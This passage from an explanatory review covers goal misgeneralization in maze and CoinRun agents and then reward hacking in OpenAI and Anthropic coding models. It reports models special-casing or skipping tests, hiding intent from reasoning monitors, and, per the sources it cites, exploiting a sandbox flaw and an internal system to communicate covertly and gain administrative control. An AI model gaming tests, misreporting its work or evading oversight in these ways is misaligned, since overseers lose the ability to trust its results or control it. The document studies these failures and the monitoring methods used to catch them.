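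The channel explains only part of the agents' behavior. In mazes with black backgrounds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that how strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They also trained 512 agents on a white line, and some behaved unlike any of the others. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well.

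A team could therefore train an agent, find out which feature it follows, and still be wrong about the next agent trained with the same code. At best, the team could predict a probability for each feature, and it would need many runs to estimate those probabilities. The choice of channel may matter less outside toy games, because real images rarely contain pure colors.

### Predicting preferences from an agent's training

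In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such forecasts systematic. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. Another 190 trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in some of their mazes. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between two objects in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which combined four colors and six shapes.

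The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. But Langosco and colleagues also used one, so the type of network cannot be the whole explanation. The preference also had exceptions within the new experiments: the agent trained on a red diamond mostly followed red, although the one trained on a red cross mostly followed crosses.

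Agents kept valuing features of their earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, which interfered with learning the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than did an agent trained only on red crosses.

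Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object $x$, and the probability of reaching it when the maze also contains $y$, are

$$V(x)=\phi_x\cdot S\,w,\qquad P(x)=\frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)}+e^{V(y)}+1}$$

- $\phi_x$ lists the features of the object, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else.
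- $w$ holds the ten numbers that change during the simulated training.
- $S$ is a table, the same for every agent, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
- The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object.

In the simplest case, the simulated maze contains only the training goal $g$, so the term for $y$ disappears. The simulation then raises $J=P(g)+\tau\,h(P(g))$, where $h$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, and $\tau$ sets how much weight it gets. Applying the chain rule gives the direction of each update:

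$$\nabla_w J=\big(1-\tau V(g)\big)\,P(g)\,\big(1-P(g)\big)\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

The updates stop when $V(g)$ reaches $1/\tau$. Brown and Young's data gave a $\tau$ of 0.698, so the goal's value settles at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. For a second goal, the simulation starts from the numbers it ended with for the first, so early goals can persist.

The fitted numbers reproduce the difference between crosses and diamonds. After simulated training on a red cross, the agent chooses a blue cross over a red plus sign in 83% of the cases where it reaches either. After simulated training on a red diamond, it chooses the red plus sign over a blue diamond in 67% of such cases.

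The same arithmetic suggests why an old goal can weaken a new one. For an untrained agent, training has to raise the value of a red cross from −1.38 to 1.43. If the agent has already learned to reach red diamonds, red has gained value, so a red cross starts at −0.04. Its value has to rise only about half as far, and the cross shape gains about half as much. Brown and Young point out the similarity to a classic model of animal conditioning, in which an animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a tone that comes on with the light.

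They compared the full method with versions that leave out part of an agent's history. The table shows how often each version correctly picked the object that the agent reached more often, again excluding near-ties. The last column excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

| Version of the method | All outcomes | Choice between the two objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 79.0% |
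| Ignoring the order of the goals | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Using only the last goal | 77.3% | 71.7% |

The 79.0% figure is more relevant to predicting which of two proxies will win, where guessing would get 50%. Knowing the earlier goals helped considerably, but their order added little.

These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the method, but overfitting does not seem serious. When they held back a quarter of the training histories, the average error on those was 0.153, compared with 0.151 when they fitted the method to all of them. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal and used it to predict the agents with two, the error rose to 0.185, still about half the 0.378 that uniform guesses would give.

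The experiments used a toy setting with one network design, one training algorithm, and at most two goals in a row. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so some of the remaining errors may be due to chance, which no account of an agent's training could predict.

The method also works only with features that somebody has already listed. Its ten features are four colors and six shapes, so it could not represent the behavior of the mouse that walked to the upper right corner. Brown and Young also needed results from many similar agents to fit the table $S$, and a team about to make one expensive training run would not have them.

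## How many counterexamples in training were enough

A designer who can name a proxy can guard against it by adding training levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. The one-in-a-hundred example suggests that a few such levels may change very little. In experiments, the share needed ranged from about 1% of the levels to about 10%. In one maze, levels that moved the target only slightly helped little, however common they were.

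### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin lay in a random place instead of at the end of the level. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was far less likely to run past a moved coin. Larger shares reduced the failure further, as the team had expected. If these runs used the team's usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. The team did not try any share between zero and 2%, so the smallest share that would be enough for CoinRun is unknown.

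Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. In their replication, the coin could lie anywhere between a chosen point and the end of the level, and they varied that point in steps of a tenth of the level's length. Spreading the coin over the last 20% was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one in training.

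A range of 20% still produced many counterexamples. With steps of a tenth, the coin could lie 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so it would have fallen short of the end in about two-thirds of the levels. The result held on average over ten random seeds, with a different training algorithm from Langosco's and a network that had a memory, so the guard's success does not seem to depend on the details of one training setup.

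The same idea worked much less well in the maze where the mouse had learned to go to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The team found this somewhat surprising. If the size is the side of a square and every cell is equally likely, a region of size 4 puts the cheese outside the exact corner in 15 out of 16 levels.

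### Why the amount differs

Those 15 levels penalize a mouse that walks to the exact corner and stops, but one that walks to the upper right and then looks around for the cheese still earns full reward in every training level. A maze with the cheese three cells from the corner therefore doesn't distinguish this broader proxy from the intended goal of reaching the cheese wherever it is. The number of counterexamples in training depends on which version of the proxy is being tested.

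Coins in the last 20% of CoinRun were enough, even though "run right, then look for the coin" would also have worked there. This may be because CoinRun's image follows the character, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin near the middle. In the maze, by contrast, the image shows where the mouse is in relation to the corner. Neither team tested this explanation.

Training also needs more counterexamples to overcome a proxy that the network can learn easily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish and only the cheese earns a reward. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and, in the main experiments, six identical grids marking the dish. With six dish grids, the cheese and the dish had to be apart in about 1% of the levels for ordinary training to teach the agent to seek the cheese. With only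 one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at much smaller shares. The reward and the mazes were the same in both cases, so the extra copies of the dish alone increased the share of counterexamples needed.

Longer training can partly make up for having few counterexamples. When the cheese and the dish were apart in 0.1% of levels, the agent still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but it gradually stopped doing so as the team continued the run. At lower shares, longer training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the team's alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

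The number of counterexamples needed may also depend on what the agent has already learned. Brown and Young compare how an old goal weakened a new one in their mazes to "gradient starvation", in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. By the same logic, more counterexamples might be needed if they arrive after the agent has settled on a proxy, but their experiments did not test this.

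Sometimes training lacks counterexamples because its episodes end too early. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When these agents played for 200 steps, they kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained for the full 200. The reward was informative even in the short episodes, since agents earned points for apples and never for shields, but those agents lacked experience of situations in which collecting shields was a waste of time.

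### When a proxy is close enough to optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the question of dose a mathematical form. They scale rewards so that every policy's return lies between 0 and 1, and they use four quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.
- $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels after training, when people use the agent. This is larger than $\alpha$.
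- $C$ measures how costly the proxy is. On each distinguishing level, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return.
- $\varepsilon$ is the optimization tolerance. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the theory assumes only that it finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Write $V(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ and $V^*$ for the best achievable average. Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and satisfies

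$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ \ge\ V^*_{\text{train}}-\varepsilon,\qquad V_{\text{use}}(\pi)\ <\ V^*_{\text{use}}-\beta C.$$

A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses nothing on levels that are not distinguishing, because there it is also optimal for the intended objective. It loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share $\alpha$ of training. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

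Suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and training may stop once the average reward is within 2% of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99, and the best possible average is 1, so training may stop with this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after training, the same mouse averages 0.10.

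Raising the share above the tolerance rules out the pure proxy, but it still leaves room for a policy that goes to the corner some of the time. A policy that fails in a fraction $f$ of the distinguishing levels loses $\alpha f$ on average, so training can accept any $f$ up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With the same 2% tolerance, this gives:

| Share of training levels with moved cheese | Training score of a mouse that always goes to the corner | Largest acceptable failure rate on moved cheese |
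|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4% |

This fits the CoinRun finding that making 2% of training levels counterexamples helped a great deal and larger shares helped more. The table also shows how a small share of counterexamples can mislead a designer. At 1%, the training score looks excellent whether or not the mouse has learned to find the cheese, and only a separate test on levels with moved cheese would show whether it has.

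The theorem establishes that a bad outcome is possible but does not give its probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ before a run, so a designer cannot use the theorem to calculate a safe share of counterexamples. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may have done so because the run came within 2% of the best score, or because the coin was easy for the network to learn once the two strategies led to different results.

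### Training against the worst levels

Since the trouble comes from averaging over levels in which the proxy works, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the policy does worst. They measure this by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level $\ell$ and what the policy earns there:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)$$

The aim is to find the *minimax regret* policy, the one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. This is like a game in which an adversary program chooses the training levels, looking for ones with high regret, while the agent learns to do better on them.

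By Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on every mixture of levels, including the one it encounters in use. The argument assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

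In the numerical example, the mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on any solvable level where it misses the cheese. A regret of 1 far exceeds the tolerance of 0.02, so the adversary needs to find only one such level. The condition no longer depends on the share $\alpha$, because a perfect adversary can find such a level however rarely ordinary sampling would produce it.

An adversary that chooses the levels with the lowest return favors unsolvable ones, because no policy earns anything in a maze whose cheese is walled off. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach in the corner maze, unsolvable levels filled around 80% of the adversary's collection under most training mixtures, although about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so selecting for high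 regret does not favor it.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot tell levels apart. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The best a policy can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of one half on each. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent's regret is no higher than this on any level, the adversary will choose only levels where the agent cannot reduce its regret further. The agent could still be losing almost half the reward on other levels that are solvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore add this unavoidable regret to the tolerance in their version of the theorem for partially observed levels.

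### The experiments with an imperfect adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid mazes: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and a version of Barnett's keys and chests. In the keys-and-chests maze, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with zero and 100% for comparison.

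The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, trains on levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture. The team compared it with two practical adversaries. *Robust prioritized level replay* stores 4,096 levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. It can reuse only levels that the random generator has already produced. *ACCEL* also makes edited copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting place but not the cheese's position or the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could make more counterexamples from a rare one but could not create the first.

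Both adversaries use the best possible return on a level, which a designer usually doesn't know. The team tried both a realistic estimate, which was the highest return the agent had ever earned on that level, and an exact calculation, which would be impractical in most real tasks. The estimate makes a level look harder than it is if the agent has never done well on it.

| Game | Ordinary random training | Regret-based training |
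|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Failed until the share reached about 10% | Every method held at 1%, and some held below that |
| Cheese on a dish | Held from about 1% | Held at some smaller shares |
| Keys and chests | Failed until about 10% | Worked with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

When counterexamples made up 1% of training levels in the corner maze, ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner, while the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese. The failed agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on the test levels they competently reached the corner or the dish. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination and was robust in all three games at every share of counterexamples above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

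These methods roughly doubled training time in the two cheese mazes, from 40 minutes to about 80 on one graphics processor, because the adversary needs extra attempts to estimate regret. That extra time could reasonably go to doubling the length of ordinary training instead. The long runs with the dish suggest that this would help somewhat but would not close the gap at the lowest shares, though that comparison covered only one game and three random seeds.

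Keys and chests is the exception, and it should worry designers because it is the game most like a real task with several stages. Chests are scarce in its distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. Suppose an agent can reach three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and still opens one. Its highest return so far equals its current return, so its estimated regret is zero even though it is missing two chests. That estimate gives the adversary no basis for keeping the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility then became a disadvantage because its edits multiplied the levels that the faulty estimates had favored.

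The signal in this game can also be weak because delaying a reward barely reduces its value. Each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.999, so a 20-step detour to collect a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by only about 2%. Unless detours use up the 128 steps available, many of these counterexamples barely penalize the proxy, so counting them all equally in $\alpha$ overstates how much training discouraged it.

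### What the designers still had to foresee

Designers did not have to tell the adversaries which proxy to look for. Nothing in the adversaries' code refers to a preference for corners, and the same search applied to dishes and keys. In this respect, minimax regret requires less foresight than the CoinRun guard, which depended on somebody suspecting that the agent was running to the right.

An adversary such as ACCEL can find counterexamples only if the space of levels it searches contains them. When the random generator produced no counterexamples, ACCEL's usual edits didn't produce any either. With edits that could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the failure, even though the generator still produced no counterexamples. Whoever wrote those edits had to recognize that the position of the cheese could change. This takes less foresight than predicting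 that the mouse will go to the corner, but a designer can still miss it. CoinRun's original generator always put the coin at the far right, so an adversary limited to its levels could not have found a coin anywhere else.

According to Shah and colleagues, the core difficulty with adding variety to training is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before anyone uses the system. Designers often fail to do this even in image classification. In one example from Shah and colleagues, researchers found that a program for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. A search through possible photographs would have exposed the problem only if somebody had thought to include adding and removing rulers.

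Designers who do suspect a specific proxy may not need an adversary. They can make the counterexamples common, which takes little work when it only means moving some cheese. They should probably keep some ordinary levels too, because agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on levels with the usual proportions. But the counterexamples can be too rare to help. In the corner maze, if a team had foreseen the proxy and moved the cheese in 1% of the levels, ordinary training would still have produced an agent that pursued the proxy.

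Both kinds of guard also need a correct reward in the added levels. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this requirement with ACE, which explored the first 50 steps of 50 unrewarded levels before a person chose the goal. The person only had to recognize the proxy on the screen, not predict it beforehand. But someone still had to supply levels in which the coin had been moved.

An adversary could make things worse if the reward is wrong, because it calculates regret from that same reward. Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing tests, and on some problems special-casing passes the tests but an honest attempt fails. A model that attempts those problems honestly has high regret on them, so the adversary would give it more of them, and each one would push it toward special-casing.

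## Special-cased tests in OpenAI and Anthropic coding models

A coding model that special-cases its tests still gets its reward, unlike an agent that runs past a displaced coin. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built guards against special-casing and have described what their models learned anyway.

### Why special-casing pays

In a typical training environment, a coding model gets a copy of a software project and a request, such as to fix a bug. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and submits its work. The environment then runs tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the output with an expected value. If every test passes, the attempt earns a reward of 1.

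Code can pass its tests without working, because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. If four tests check a function that should integrate any formula, code that recognizes those four formulas and returns stored answers will pass. Correct code can also fail, if a test expects the wrong value.

Developers commonly use these guards:

- *Hidden tests* check the submitted code on inputs the model has not seen.
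- *Protected test files* keep the model from rewriting the tests to match its code.
- *Repaired environments* no longer contain faulty tests or ways around the tests.
- *Classifiers* are monitors that sort attempts into honest ones and suspected cheating.
- *Penalties* lower the reward of an attempt that another guard has caught.

How much a guard has to catch depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest attempt passes and $q$ the chance that a special-cased one passes the visible tests. The guard catches a share $d$ of the special-cased attempts that pass, and each of those earns $-c$ instead of 1. The average rewards are

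$$R_{\text{honest}}=p,\qquad R_{\text{special}}=q\,\big[(1-d)-c\,d\big]$$

and special-casing earns less once $d$ exceeds $(1-p/q)/(1+c)$. If special-cased code passes 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, the guard has to catch these shares:

| | Honest attempts pass 40% of the time | Honest attempts never pass |
|---|---|---|
| A caught attempt earns 0 | 56% | 100% |
| A caught attempt earns −1 | 28% | 50% |

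When a faulty test makes it impossible to pass honestly, honest attempts earn no reward, so special-casing is favored if it succeeds even rarely. A guard that only cancels the reward therefore has to catch every special-cased attempt, which is a good reason to repair environments before building better monitors. Adding a penalty reduces the share of attempts the guard has to catch, but those it misses still earn full reward, so training can favor the kinds of special-casing that the guard doesn't detect.

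### Two exploits in an OpenAI training run

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, had learned two exploits during training. Both worked in all of its coding environments. In one, the model's code ended the test program early in a way that counted as success, so some tests never ran. In the other, its code made the testing software skip tests.

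Some exploits were specific to one task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces passages of a model's reasoning from Baker and colleagues' paper. One contains a plan to make a checking function always report success. Another, which ends with "Let's hack," contains a plan to skip the real work whenever the input is empty.

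This frank reasoning made the cheating easy to find. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the attempts and flag suspicious ones. It caught 95% of the attempts that used the two widespread exploits when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. During an internal run, the monitor alerted the engineers to the early-exit exploit, and they repaired the environment and retrained the model.

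This kind of monitor requires less foresight than a repair does, because engineers only have to expect some sort of cheating without predicting how the model will do it. They could block the early exit only after they knew about it, and by then the model had already learned to use it.

Baker and colleagues also tried including the monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning in the reward. This helped with moderate training, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped stating its intention to cheat in its reasoning. The researchers warned developers against applying strong pressure of this kind because it could remove their best way to detect cheating.

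### Anthropic names the shortcut and trains again

Anthropic publicly described special-casing in February 2025 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document covering the model's testing and risks. According to Anthropic, the model usually tried several general solutions first. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected, often with a comment labeling the special case. It also sometimes changed the tests.

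Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in ordinary use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, though the card gives no rate for it, and Anthropic partially mitigated it before launch.

Another experiment in the same card suggests that monitors should not rely on a model's reasoning alone. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with various clues, including checking code that contained the answer. When this code changed the model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the clue at a rate of 0.00 on both sets of questions. The reasoning that OpenAI's monitor read contained more evidence of exploits, perhaps because OpenAI's model had to plan them over several steps, while a model can copy an answer without planning.

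By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it had identified the specific proxy and built guards against it. Anthropic reported that it developed classifiers for the hard-coding seen in Sonnet 3.7 and for broader attempts to game a task, and trained human reviewers to recognize reward hacks in its coding environments. It also made the environments harder to exploit, adjusted the reward, and rewrote instructions that had conflicted with the reward. Throughout training, it tracked several measures of reward hacking as an early warning.

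The first of these measures used difficult problems from Anthropic's training distribution that had reasonable honest solutions. The second used tasks that looked like ordinary user requests but were impossible because of a faulty test, a missing component or something similar. The third was how often the models cheated in two of the training environments themselves. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with Claude Opus 4.1, repeats the measurements for the newer model:

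| Measurement | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems, judged by classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Solvable problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, with a request not to hard-code | 80% | 7% | 19% | 18% |
| Training environment 1 | 54% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Training environment 2 | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

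The guards seem to have worked, but unevenly. On solvable problems, the classifier's rate fell from 44% to less than 10% for both Claude 4 models. On impossible tasks without the extra request, the models still cheated about half the time. The threshold calculation would predict this kind of difference, because cheating is much harder to prevent when honest work earns nothing. Anthropic did not test that explanation, and a model may also cheat on an impossible task because it has tried everything else.

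The first row probably exaggerates the improvement. Anthropic chose those problems by hand because Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to game them, so they make that model look worse than a random set would. A successor may look better on them even if its general tendency is the same. The training environments do not have this bias unless Anthropic chose them in the same way, and the rate in the first of them fell from 54% to 13% and 15%.

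Hidden tests also showed a smaller improvement than the classifier did. For Sonnet 4, the rate fell by about half on the hidden tests and by about nine-tenths according to the classifier. Hidden tests can fail honest code with ordinary bugs, which would keep the rate they measure above zero even if the model never cheated. The gap could also mean that training removed the kinds of cheating the classifier recognized and left others in place. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

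Anthropic later found an error in its figures for impossible tasks with the extra request. It corrected the rate for Opus 4 from 5% to 19% and the rate for Sonnet 4 from 10% to 7%. This reversed the models' ranking, but the caption under the corrected table still describes Opus 4 as the better of the two on this measure. Anthropic's text still gives an average decrease of 67% for Opus 4, although averaging the six corrected rates gives a decrease of 61% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4.

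In one of the impossible tasks, the models had to write an integration function, but one of the four tests expected a wrong answer. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct general solution and then added special cases for all four tests. Opus 4 added one only for the faulty test and told the user that the expected value appeared to be incorrect. When also asked not to hard-code, Opus 4 left the test failing and reported the mistake. A classifier that only checks for special cases would treat the first two attempts alike, though the second is much less harmful to a user who reads the explanation.

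Anthropic described Opus 4.1's tendencies as very similar to Opus 4's, with slight regressions on some measures. It thought the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in actual use. The rate in the first training environment fell from 15% to 10%, while four of the other five rates rose by one to three points. Anthropic gives no margins of error, so changes this small could be noise.

### Later models, different tests

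Anthropic's figures from 2026 do not continue this series. Anthropic again investigated reward hacking in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and it did so for Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview results, gives these rates of cheating:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems, with a request not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
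| Impossible tasks using a graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks using a graphical interface, with a request not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

According to the digest, Mythos Preview had lower rates on impossible coding problems than all previous models. But Sonnet 4 scored 7% with a similar request in 2025, well below Mythos Preview's 20.0%. Either the 2026 problems must be different or the comparison must leave out some earlier models, so the figures of 51% in 2025 and 37.5% in 2026 don't show a trend.

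The comparison between the two 2026 models is better, but the test may be small. All four rates for coding problems are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If there were 40, the fall from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three attempts, which could easily be due to chance, and the fall from 37.5% to 20.0% is a difference of seven.

*Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles what 13 Anthropic cards, ending with Mythos Preview's, report about reward hacking. It describes a pattern in which Anthropic uses its current best model to monitor the training of the next one. Each monitor therefore has knowledge of earlier cheating, but may be less capable than the model it monitors.

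A company's published rate of reward hacking depends partly on which workarounds it counts. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test in which Opus 4.5 got around an airline-style restriction in a way the policy's writers had not anticipated. The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but added that getting around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. More explicit policy wording removed the behavior.

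Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found a group of incidents, some involving disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In these incidents, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. An outside partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

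A model can cheat in fewer than 0.01% of all completions and still cheat on nearly 50% of impossible tasks. If one completion in 10,000 involves a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, and it cheats on half of those, it cheats in 0.005% of all completions. The overall rate is more useful for estimating how often users encounter cheating, while the rate on impossible tasks is better for finding out what the model does when it gets stuck.

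### METR's measurements

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of METR's machine-learning research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of METR's software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could generally see the code that scored it. In a smaller experiment, whose results Rogero reproduces, METR measured a rate of 80%, and differently worded requests to behave left the rate between 70% and 95%.

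METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers February and March. According to Rogero, it reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. The model used various elaborate methods to reach the grading criteria inside the testing software. The figure includes failed attempts to cheat, and the early version of the benchmark may have had flaws that its designers later fixed. Even so, a developer relying on the 45.0% from Anthropic's own tests with impossible coding problems would have been poorly prepared for a rate this high.

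METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. METR did not publish the rate. In some tasks, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, which are meant to guard against special-casing. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

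The cheating made it impossible to measure the model's ability reliably. METR estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
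| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these estimates robust. It also cautioned that the wording of the tasks and surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

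In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," as R&D World reported. That statement includes no rate to compare with Anthropic's. METR's measurements of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol cannot show a trend across OpenAI's models, because METR tested the two on different tasks and published no percentage for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Training or testing?

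Most of these measurements come from evaluations, where cheating earns no reward that could change the model. They show how a trained model behaves, but can't by themselves show that training selected for that behavior, because a capable model that has to reach a target may come up with an exploit for the first time during the evaluation.

The evidence from training is narrower and more direct. Baker and colleagues watched two exploits become more common during a training run that rewarded both, and Anthropic traced special-casing in Sonnet 3.7 to the model's reinforcement learning. The rates from Anthropic's two training environments measure behavior where the reward applied, but do not show how that behavior changed during a run.

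Rogero describes another study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The researchers gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, and put these preferences in conflict. The model strongly favored the grader's preferences, and did so more as training progressed. If training selects for attention to the grader itself, the model may try other ways around the tests after developers fix one.

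Rogero describes something similar at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. For more than two months, models in training had been exploiting an internal software-management system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this in early July, when the system crashed. The company removed the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training during those two months reinforced the search for exploits. This is plausible, but the sequence of events alone does not prove it.

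### Are the rates falling?

Anthropic's claim that the Claude 4 models special-case tests less than Sonnet 3.7 is credible. The decrease appeared with two methods of judging solvable problems, two kinds of impossible-task prompt and two training environments. Independent work somewhat supports the idea that Claude models differ from others. Rogero cites *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which found that more capable models generally cheated more often but Claude models were an exception.

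The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero's summary, the coding company Cursor also found that they do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while *SpecBench* (2026) found that they cheat less. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions of them. A company can therefore reduce cheating on easier problems and still see it on harder ones.

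Longer tasks can have the same effect without any change in the model's tendencies. A model with a 1% chance of trying an exploit at each decision, independently of the others, would try at least one in about 10% of tasks with 10 decisions and 80% of tasks with 160. If a new model halved the chance per decision but took on tasks four times as long, it would cheat in a larger share of its tasks. Real decisions are not independent, since models cheat mostly when they are stuck, but the calculation shows why a falling rate on short problems is compatible with METR's 80% on MirrorCode.

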